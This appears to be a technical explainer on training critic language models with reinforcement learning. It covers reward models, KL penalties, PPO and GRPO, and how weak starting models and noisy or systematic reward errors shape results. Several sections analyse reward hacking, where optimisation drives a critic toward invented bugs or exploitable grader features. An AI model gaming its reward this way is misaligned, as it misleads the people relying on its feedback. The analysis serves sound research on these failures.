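# How the starting model and reward errors affect reinforcement learning of critic models

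## How critic models are trained, and where the starting model and the reward come in

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that writes feedback on another model's answer. Developers build critics to help people check answers that are hard to judge unaided, and to give the answering model feedback it can use to revise its work. Training usually has two parts. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example critiques. During reinforcement learning, it writes its own critiques, a reward scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring critiques more likely. The starting model is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. A weak starting model or an unreliable reward can lead to a poor critic. Much of the evidence about these two problems comes from chat assistants, which developers train in nearly the same way through reinforcement learning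 from human feedback (RLHF).

### Two critiques of one wrong answer

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper on a critic called CriticGPT, illustrates its data collection with a small programming task. A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. The original answer correctly creates a new empty list n times. A contractor then edits the code to create one empty list and repeat it n times. The result looks the same when printed, but all n entries refer to a single list in memory, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

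Critique A, from the paper, is that the code makes multiple references to the same list, so editing one will change the others. Critique B, invented for contrast, is the false claim that the function crashes when n is zero and needs a check for that case. In fact, Python returns an empty list when a program repeats a list zero times. A hurried reader might still accept Critique B because it includes a specific input and a proposed repair.

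### From pretraining to a reward model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model may contain enough information about Python to produce critique A but still rarely produce it when prompted for comments on the code.

Supervised fine-tuning is meant to change that. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, a paper from 2026 that uses SFT on critiques to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, gives the usual loss:

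$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,y,c)} \log P(c \mid q, y; \theta)$$

Here q is the question, y the answer under review, c the example critique and θ the model's parameters. Minimising the loss raises the probability of every example critique, including any false ones.

The example critiques come from different sources. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, collected them from people and trained on them without reinforcement learning. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, write the critiques, and filtered them by whether the revised answer was correct. McAleese and colleagues describe no separate SFT on critiques, and CriticGPT began from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. Starting models therefore differ considerably in how much they have been prepared to write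 critiques.

If the reward is to come from human preferences, the developer next samples several critiques of the same answer and asks people to rank them. A rater who places A above B supplies one comparison. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out for language models in general. For critiques it reads:

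$$P(c_1 \succ c_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp r^*(x,c_1)}{\exp r^*(x,c_1) + \exp r^*(x,c_2)} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,c_1) - r^*(x,c_2)\big)$$

Here, x is the question together with the answer under review, and $c_1 \succ c_2$ means that a rater prefers the first critique to the second. The function r\* is a hidden score on which people's choices are assumed to depend, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the first critique's score minus the second's into the probability that the rater prefers the first. A difference of zero gives 50 per cent, a difference of one about 73 per cent, and a difference of three about 95 per cent.

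Nobody can observe r\*, so the developer fits a network, the reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters φ, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,c_w,c_l)\sim\mathcal{C}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,c_w) - r_\phi(x,c_l)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of comparisons, 𝔼 an average over it, and $c_w$ and $c_l$ the winning and losing critiques.

These formulas have no term for whether a critique is true. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states explicitly that a preference probability above one half implies a higher hidden reward. If 60 per cent of raters wrongly prefer critique B, B's r\* is higher by about 0.4, and a perfectly fitted reward model will reproduce their mistake.

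The starting model can also affect the reward directly. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build the reward model from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. If the starting model cannot tell A from B, a reward model built from it may have the same weakness.

### Optimising under a KL penalty

With a reward in hand, the developer adjusts the critic to maximise

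$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,c) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this objective, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training inputs, π is the critic in training (its "policy", a probability for every possible critique c of an input x), and r is the reward, which for a preference-trained critic is $r_\phi$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over critiques that the current critic writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty matters because it keeps the critic near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the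 output.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues also state:

$$\pi(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for a critique by an exponential of the reward. If the starting model writes critique A once in a hundred attempts and critique B twenty times, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by about 3β for the two to become equally likely, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the reward favours B, B becomes even more likely relative to A. If the starting model gives A a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the reward. Actual training only approximates this solution. Xi and colleagues also print the two models inside the penalty in the opposite order, and the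 formula does not hold exactly for that version.

Findings differ on how much the penalty matters in practice. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found it critical to stable training at a weight of 0.05. They also report that a team at Anthropic saw no significant effect at 0.001. The fifty-fold difference in weight may explain most of the disagreement.

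### PPO, GRPO and the two meanings of "critic"

Most early RLHF work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each token, PPO needs an advantage A, which estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation comes from an additional network, the value model, which predicts future reward from the text so far. PPO then computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, ρ = π_new/π_old, and maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant. Clipping removes any extra gain from a very large change in the token's probability. In total, PPO uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model.

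Reinforcement learning papers often call the value model a "critic". For example, the "critic model" in Zheng and colleagues' paper outputs numbers and writes no feedback. Xi and colleagues use "critic" for the model that writes feedback and "actor" for the model that answers, although in their set-up the actor stays fixed and the critic is the policy being trained. It is clearer to use "critic" only for the model that writes feedback and "value model" for the network in PPO that outputs numbers.

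Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model, does away with the value model. For each input it samples a group of G outputs, scores them all, and sets

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of output i and std is the standard deviation within the group. Take four critiques of the list function, of which only the first leads to a correct repair. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43. The first critique gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, chose GRPO for their critic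 of code after PPO proved unstable, with value networks that gave noisy estimates of critique quality.

Subtracting the mean cancels any error that shifts all critiques of the same answer by the same amount. But dividing by the standard deviation gives a false reward the most influence, per critique, where the starting model almost never succeeds. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. If all 64 critiques in a group should fail but a faulty check passes one, that critique gets an advantage of about +7.9. In a group where half succeed, a wrongly passed critique gets about +1.

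### Three rewards for a critique

Developers have used three kinds of reward for critics. The first is the preference reward model described above. For the second, the revision reward, a model revises the answer using the critique, and the reward is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The third, the verdict reward, depends only on the critic's final judgement of the answer, and is 1 if that judgement is correct. The two critiques of the list function would score as follows.

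| Reward | Critique A (finds the shared list) | Critique B (claims a crash at zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | High, if raters understood the bug | Possibly high, if raters did not run the code |
| Revision reward | 1 if the revising model repairs the line | Usually 0, but 1 if the revising model happens to rewrite the line correctly |
| Verdict reward | 1, for judging the answer wrong | 1, for judging the answer wrong |

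Only the preference reward model is learned. The revision and verdict rewards can come from a fixed rule, such as a set of unit tests or a match with a known solution. Both are indirect, because neither involves checking the critique's claims. Xi and colleagues use the terms differently and call the verdict reward "direct". That is fair if the aim is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the reward is an indirect measure of feedback, since B gets the full reward.

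Some methods combine these types of reward. *RefCritic* (2025) adds a verdict reward to a revision reward. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) collects preferences between revised answers and rewards the critiques that led to the better ones, so its reward is both learned and indirect.

Results on indirect rewards still bear on learned ones, because the update treats them alike. *DeepSeekMath* shows that SFT, PPO, GRPO and several other methods all multiply the gradient of an output's log-probability by a coefficient. The reward affects the update only through that coefficient, whether a rule or a network produced it. The paper adds that existing methods use the reward without allowing for errors in it. A broken test that wrongly gives a reward of 1 therefore changes the critic in the same way as an equally wrong score from a reward model. Evidence about where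 the errors occur carries over less well, because a reward model can become less accurate as the critic's writing drifts from the text on which people gave their preferences, while a test suite keeps applying the same checks.

### What can vary in the starting model

Starting models differ most obviously in size. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models of differing capability and found that the larger ones wrote more helpful critiques.

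The amount of supervised training varies too. For artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, the same team trained on 50,000 critiques from a hand-coded program, which would be expensive to buy from human experts. To control quality, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) takes step-by-step critiques from a stronger model, such as GPT-5, and discards those whose score for the final answer disagrees with a rule-based check. A wrong comment on an earlier step can still pass that filter.

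Output format affects the reward. The critic that Xie and colleagues trained writes an analysis, then suggestions, then a verdict of correct or incorrect, and they list learning this format as one of the benefits of SFT. A model that leaves out the verdict cannot earn a reward for it, however good its analysis, so some of the early improvement during reinforcement learning may come from learning the format.

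Finally, the random seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the order of the data and the model's sampled outputs. Xie and colleagues plot standard errors across five seeds. These errors measure variation in training only if each seed is a separate training run. Sampling repeatedly from one trained critic would measure only the variation in that critic's outputs.

### What can go wrong in the reward

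A random reward error is a mistake unrelated to the features of the output, such as a label that a tired annotator flips by accident. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20 per cent of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of mathematical solution steps, are wrong. The figure comes from a comment in the dataset's public issue tracker. These mistakes may be random, but some may well follow a pattern.

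A systematic reward error recurs on outputs that share a certain feature, so a model can learn to exploit it during training. Zheng and colleagues looked at the Chinese test examples on which their reward model and human raters disagreed most. The higher-scoring responses were notably longer, and nearly all of them contained made-up facts. They inspected only several samples, too few to estimate how often this happens. A critic trained on a reward with the same fault could raise its score by adding more invented bugs to critique B.

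Sampling variance can occur even when every check is accurate. Suppose critique A leads to a correct repair in 60 per cent of attempts. With one attempt per critique, the revision reward for A is 0 in 40 per cent of cases, although neither the critique nor the test is at fault. Averaging over more attempts reduces this variance but takes more compute. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* says that its estimates of a critique's usefulness are inaccurate for a similar reason, and that better estimates would need more data and more preference judgements.

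## What theory predicts about weak starting models and unreliable rewards

Most of the theory concerns a simple case in which a critique is either good or bad, and an accurate reward gives 1 to a good critique and 0 to a bad one. In a hypothetical example, a weak critic writes a good critique in 1 per cent of attempts when reinforcement learning begins, and a stronger critic does so in 20 per cent.

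### The optimum under a KL penalty

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective follows from one substitution. For a single input, the objective is

$$\sum_c \pi(c)\Big[r(c) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}\Big]$$

Write π\* for the solution given earlier, and spell out its constant Z:

$$Z = \sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}$$

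Taking logarithms of the second definition gives r(c) = β log(π\*(c)/π_ref(c)) + β log Z. With this expression in place of r(c), the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

Now suppose that good critiques earn Δ more than bad ones. If $p_0$ is the starting probability of a good critique and p its probability at the optimum, then

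$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a good critique by e², or about 7.4. Under the same reward and penalty, the weak critic's probability of producing a good critique rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent (odds of 1 to 99 become 7.4 to 99), and the stronger critic's rises from 20 per cent to about 65 per cent (odds of 1 to 4 become 7.4 to 4).

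A developer could help the weak critic by lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty. Reaching 90 per cent requires a β of about 0.15 for the weak critic and about 0.28 for the stronger one. The weak critic also has to move much further from its reference model (a KL divergence of 3.8, compared with 1.1 for the stronger critic), which is risky when the reward is learned.

With a KL penalty, critiques that earn the same reward keep their relative frequencies from the starting model at the optimum. A verdict reward gives 1 both to the critique that finds the shared list and to the one that invents a crash at zero. If the starting model writes the false critique twenty times as often as the true one, so does the optimal critic. Removing the penalty may make this worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO without a KL penalty as a competition between recurring types of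 output. In its model, the correct type with the highest starting probability eventually displaces the other correct ones. A verdict reward counts both critiques as correct, so the false one, which starts out more common, would eventually displace the true one.

### Why learning stalls when rewards are nearly equal

The optimum describes where training would end, and a real run may stop long before that. How fast the critic improves depends on the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

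$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(c) - m)\,\nabla \log \pi(c)\big]$$

Here m is the critic's mean reward. If nearly every critique the critic is likely to write earns about m, the bracket is close to zero and so is the gradient, whether m is high or low.

In GRPO the effect is easy to count. With an accurate right-or-wrong reward, only a mixed group, one that contains both good and bad critiques, produces a nonzero advantage. The probability of a mixed group of size G is

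$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With groups of 8, about 8 per cent of the weak critic's groups provide a learning signal, compared with about 83 per cent of the stronger critic's. Groups of 64 raise the weak critic's share to about 47 per cent but require eight times as much generation.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version. For a single input x, let V be the expected reward and STD the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. Then

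$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$$

where L is the output length and γ measures how strongly the network's raw scores for the next token respond to its parameters. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the model turns its scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. It concerns the exact gradient, so sampling more outputs does not remove the problem. Optimisers such as Adam do not remove it either. They rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and an input with almost no reward variation still contributes almost nothing to that batch.

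The true gradient can be much smaller than the bound. In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of writing a good critique, the reinforcement learning gradient is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a good critique. This is 0.0099 for the weak critic and 0.16 for the stronger one, about 16 times larger. SFT on a good critique raises log p instead, and its gradient is 1 − p, or 0.99 for the weak critic and 0.80 for the stronger one. The SFT gradient is therefore largest when p is near zero, where the reinforcement learning gradient is very small, which is a reason to expect a short round of SFT beforehand to help.

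Razin and colleagues extend the bound to PPO. The same bound holds at the start of each PPO iteration, and later in the iteration it gains a term that accounts for how far the model has moved. They also compare training times in a much simpler setting, with linear models, orthogonal inputs and a very small learning rate. There, reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/STD² to make the correct label the most probable, while SFT needs only order ln(1/STD).

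A learned reward can cause the same stall even when it ranks outputs perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how long it takes to raise the expected reward on an input by a fixed amount. Their first theorem gives a lower bound on this time, of order

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_\phi \mid x')\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is measured across the reward model's scores for the starting model's outputs, then averaged over training inputs. If this variance falls to an eighth of its original value, the lower bound doubles. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the learned reward. It covers ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

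Suppose a reward model gives 0.51 to every good critique and 0.49 to every bad one. Its accuracy, the share of good-bad pairs it orders correctly, is 100 per cent, but it gives the critic very little to learn from. The second theorem in the 2025 paper shows that for any starting model there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. In the fast case, the time is at most of the order of one over the starting probability of some good output, so a weak starting model slows improvement even then. Razin and colleagues note that accurate reward models usually leave less room for exploitation, and they do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. They add that the theorem fits short training runs, which stop before exploitation sets in.

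The third theorem shows that the best reward model for fast training can depend on the starting model. One reward model can train one family of starting models quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward model does the reverse. This holds even if all the starting models have the same average true quality. For instance, a critic that never writes test cases would learn nothing from a reward model that gives high scores only to critiques with a failing test. The second and third theorems assume a tabular policy, in which every possible output has its own parameter, but experiments with language models and with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the predictions.

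GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a consistent gap of 0.02 counts as much as a gap of 1. This helps if the small gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if it reflects noise in the reward model, GRPO magnifies that noise.

### Random errors in a right-or-wrong reward

Now let the reward make mistakes. A bad critique gets a reward of 1 with probability a, the false-positive rate, and a good critique gets 0 with probability b, the false-negative rate. Write r\* for the correct reward and r̃ for the observed one. A good critique then has an expected reward of 1 − b and a bad one of a, so

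$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

Multiply both sides by g = ∇log π(c) and average over the critic's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,g] = a\,\mathbb{E}[g] + (1-a-b)\,\mathbb{E}[r^* g] = (1-a-b)\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]$$

The term with a on its own disappears because 𝔼[g] is the sum of π∇log π, which equals the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The expected policy gradient therefore points in the correct direction but is scaled down by the factor 1 − a − b. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out this relationship in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. It requires that the error rates be the same for all inputs and outputs, and that each error depend on nothing about the output except whether it is correct.

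False positives reward bad critiques at random. Rewarding one bad critique makes it more likely and the others less likely, and these changes cancel out over many samples. Good critiques still get a higher reward on average. If the false positive rate a is 0.1 and the false negative rate b is 0.2, a good critique gets an average reward of 0.8 and a bad one gets 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is the factor 1 − a − b in the formula. If a + b equals 1, the reward doesn't distinguish good critiques from bad ones, and if a + b is greater than 1, training makes the critic worse.

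For a critic with a revision reward, 1 − a − b is the probability of a correct revision after a good critique minus the probability after a bad one. The good critique in the earlier example leads to a correct repair 60 per cent of the time, so the factor is 0.6 if the revising model never repairs the code after a bad critique, but only 0.1 if it does so half the time. The revising model's randomness also adds variance to the critic's gradient, an effect Xie and colleagues analyse for their code critic.

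The same error rates affect the two critics very differently:

| With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 | 1% starting success | 20% starting success |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critiques that get a reward of 1 | 10.7% | 24% |
| Share of rewarded critiques that are good | about 7% | 67% |
| Groups of 8 with unequal rewards (accurate reward) | 60% (8%) | 89% (83%) |
| Relative number of critiques needed to measure the gradient equally well | about 20 times | about 2.3 times |

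In the third row, many more of the weak critic's groups now produce an update, but in almost nine out of ten of those groups, all eight critiques are bad. The updates from these all-bad groups cancel out only over a long run.

The last row comes from a rough signal-to-noise calculation, which assumes that g is about the same size for good and bad critiques. Reward errors reduce the signal to 0.7 of its error-free size. The noise is proportional to the standard deviation of the observed reward, which rises from 0.10 to 0.31 for the weak critic but only from 0.40 to 0.43 for the stronger one. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls to 23 per cent of its error-free value for the weak critic and 66 per cent for the stronger one. Because noise falls only with the square root of the sample size, the weak critic needs about twenty times as many critiques as it would with error-free rewards. False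 positives cause most of this increase. On its own, a = 0.1 would multiply the number of critiques needed by about 12, while b = 0.2 would multiply it by only 1.25.

GRPO's normalisation cancels a rescaling of all the rewards in a group as well as a shared shift, as Cai and colleagues show. A bare factor of 0.7 would vanish. Random errors also add variance, however, and that variance enters the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. Rad and colleagues derive the resulting gap between the average advantage of good and bad outputs:

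$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

where q is the share of outputs that get a reward of 1. For the weak critic the gap falls from about 10 to 2.3, and for the stronger one from 2.5 to 1.6. These are large-sample values. In a group of 8 with one rewarded critique, the gap is 3.0, so the weak critic would never see a gap of 10 in practice.

The same model also predicts how fast a critic learns. Without a KL penalty, the success rate p grows at a rate proportional to this gap multiplied by p²(1 − p)². The stronger critic initially improves about 65 times as fast as the weak one with an accurate reward, and about 190 times as fast with the errors. Both still approach 100 per cent eventually, as long as a + b is below 1 and the starting success rate is above zero, so Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome. False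 negatives slow learning most late in training, when the share of bad outputs falls as 1/t if b is above zero and as 1/t² if b is zero, where t is training time.

A KL penalty changes that conclusion. In the closed-form solution, random error reduces the expected reward gap from 1 to 0.7 while β stays at 0.5. The odds then grow by a factor of e^1.4, about 4.1, and the two critics end at about 4 and 50 per cent, rather than the 7 and 65 per cent they would reach without the error. Lowering β to 0.35 would restore the original optimum, but the developer would need to know the error rates to choose that value.

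El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a related result for GRPO with a KL penalty. Their analysis builds on *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), in which the proof for GRPO gives the optimum of each step as the reference model multiplied by an exponential, with normalised advantages in place of raw rewards. With random errors, the success rate at step k + 1 is approximately

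$$p_{k+1} = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-a-b}{\beta\sqrt{q_k(1-q_k)}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

The success rate always stays above that of the reference model, but it settles at a lower level than with an accurate reward. In the running example with β = 0.5, the formula predicts that both critics reach nearly 100 per cent when the reward is accurate. With the errors, it predicts that the stronger critic settles at about 84 per cent and the weak one at about 21 per cent. These exact numbers are unlikely to be accurate, because the formula assumes that every step finds the true maximum with unlimited samples, but the direction of the difference is more credible.

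One small training test, in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), fits the theory's more optimistic predictions. Flipping 10 per cent of rewards at random should have reduced the expected gradient to 0.8 of its size. After a 1-billion-parameter model had trained for 80 steps on school mathematics problems, the loss of accuracy was too small to measure. The test had only two runs, so it could have missed a modest loss.

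### Why systematic errors get worse with optimisation

Systematic errors do not cancel. Write the observed reward as r\*(c) + e(c), where e is the error for critique c. The policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e]$$

The first term pushes the critic towards better critiques, and the second pushes it towards critiques with a larger reward error. More samples make the estimates of both terms more precise, but they don't remove the second term's effect.

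The closed-form solution shows when the second push takes over. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation. Differentiating the average true reward under the optimal critic gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \tilde r)$$

where the covariance is over the optimal critic's own outputs at that λ. True quality rises as long as better critiques tend to get higher observed rewards. Once that relationship reverses, further optimisation lowers quality.

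Suppose the starting model occasionally writes a critique full of invented bugs, with probability 0.1 per cent, and a reward model scores it 1.5. Good critiques score 1 and ordinary bad ones 0. The optimal critic would then behave as follows:

| β | Good critiques, from a 20% start | Invented bugs, from a 20% start | Good critiques, from a 1% start | Invented bugs, from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
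| 0.5 | 64% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 6% | 35% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 43% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Early in training, most of the alternatives to a good critique are ordinary bad ones, which the reward model ranks correctly. Once those are rare, the choice is mainly between good critiques and invented bugs, and the reward model ranks the invented bugs higher. This harms the weak critic sooner, because its good critiques start only ten times as common as its invented bugs, compared with two hundred times for the stronger critic. The weak critic's best possible result is about 35 per cent. An error that affects one output in a thousand at the start can determine the result.

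Such exploitable features are easy to find in existing graders. Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35 to 67 per cent for language-model judges when a wrong answer opens with a promise to solve the problem step by step. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a reward for correct formatting alone brought 97 per cent of outputs into the right format, but the two runs achieved only 30 and 16 per cent of the accuracy gain that an exact reward produced.

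### Heavy-tailed errors

The example above has one fixed error of moderate size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers what happens when very large errors are possible. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats the observed reward as true quality plus an error, and distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed distributions. The probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

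If the observed reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. It can do this by producing an extreme output very rarely. Suppose the starting model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy exceeds t = 1,000 once in a thousand outputs. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of roughly 0.013. If the starting probability were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, a similar gain would need a divergence of about 0.99. When true quality is light-tailed and the extreme rewards come from errors, a policy that gains reward from rare extreme outputs at such a small divergence is on average no better in true quality than the starting model, yet its KL penalty is very small.

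This result shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may instead find policies whose reward and divergence both grow, and whose true quality might improve. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so a critic trained on a revision or verdict reward of 0 or 1 is protected from it, though not from the ordinary systematic errors described above. The scores from a preference reward model usually have no upper limit.

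With light-tailed errors, by contrast, the expected true quality of the optimal policy provably grows without limit as β approaches zero. The theorem requires true quality to be unbounded and the error to be independent of it. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Selecting outputs with ever higher observed rewards then brings average quality back to its starting value of zero. This happens because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error than from an excellent output.

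Real reward models seem to have light-tailed scores, though the evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse inputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality fell as they kept optimising against a reward model.

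### Assumptions that real training breaks

The theorems with the most precise conclusions assume exact gradients or tabular policies. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and the critic uses the same parameters for every input. A false reward on one programming task can therefore change critiques on many others. Shared parameters might spread an exploit quickly, but they might also allow accurate rewards on similar tasks to offset the false one. None of these theorems shows which effect is larger.

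The algorithms also do more than follow the gradient. Cai and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the gradient's expected direction, but they don't prove this for clipping, which can change the update's direction when the model changes quickly. Many runs also end after a few passes through the data, well before reaching an optimum.

Error rates can also change during training as the critic's writing changes. Rad and colleagues allow a and b to vary over time and note that their equation then gives only the current direction of learning. If a + b rises above 1 midway through a run, the critic stops improving and starts getting worse.

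The assumption of independent errors may be the least realistic. Cai and colleagues accept that real errors can depend on content, and this dependence adds a term to the gradient for the covariance between the error and g. El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates differ between questions but require a + b to be below 1 on every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that incorrect reference answers violate the assumptions of these error models. Such errors are common in some datasets. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of the 600 random training examples they checked from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries.

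A wrong reference answer causes the same reward errors every time its question is used. The reward rejects every correct output for that question, so b is 1, and accepts any output that matches the wrong reference. Once the model sometimes produces the matching answer, a + b exceeds 1 and training on that question favours the wrong answer. A dataset with wrong references for one question in ten might have the same overall error rate as one with randomly flipped rewards, but it would teach the model specific false answers.

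## Experiments that change the starting model

The theory predicts that a model with a low starting success rate learns slowly and may settle at a lower level. Several teams have tested how much the starting model matters by training different ones with the same reward and reinforcement learning. Their models answer questions, write code or draw diagrams. None writes critiques, so the results apply to critics only by analogy.

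### Starting with and without supervised training

In an early comparison from 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained chat assistants with PPO against a reward model of human preferences. PPO failed when the policy had not first had supervised training. How they initialised the value model made little difference to the final result.

The failure has two possible causes, which the comparison cannot separate. A model without SFT may produce too few good answers to learn from. It may also write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, making the reward model's scores unreliable.

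In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) made a similar comparison with a reward computed by a program. Their models turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in BPMN, a standard notation. The reward combines 38 metrics of syntactic quality (whether the diagram obeys the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (whether it is simple enough to read) and semantic quality (whether it matches the described process). They applied reinforcement learning to two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, either directly or after three passes of SFT on process diagrams. The algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compares four outputs for each prompt.

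The main reward weights syntactic, pragmatic and semantic quality equally and gives −1 for an invalid diagram. Under this reward, Llama's syntactic score was 0.926 with SFT and 0.664 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT also raised its pragmatic score by 0.049 and its semantic score by 0.036. For Qwen, SFT made no significant difference to syntactic or pragmatic quality and lowered semantic quality by 0.032. Rombach and colleagues conclude that SFT is indispensable for Llama and largely redundant for Qwen.

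The results under the other rewards make the conclusion about Llama less certain. The table gives syntactic quality after reinforcement learning, with the number of valid diagrams out of 105 in brackets.

| Reward | Llama, SFT first | Llama, no SFT | Qwen, SFT first | Qwen, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, −1 if invalid (main reward) | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) | 0.888 (101) | 0.875 (94) |
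| Equal weights, second implementation | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) | 0.876 (101) | 0.895 (87) |
| Equal weights, 0 if invalid | 0.917 (99) | 0.850 (76) | 0.750 (104) | 0.784 (97) |
| Triple weight on syntax | 0.662 (82) | 0.769 (26) | 0.881 (99) | 0.898 (90) |
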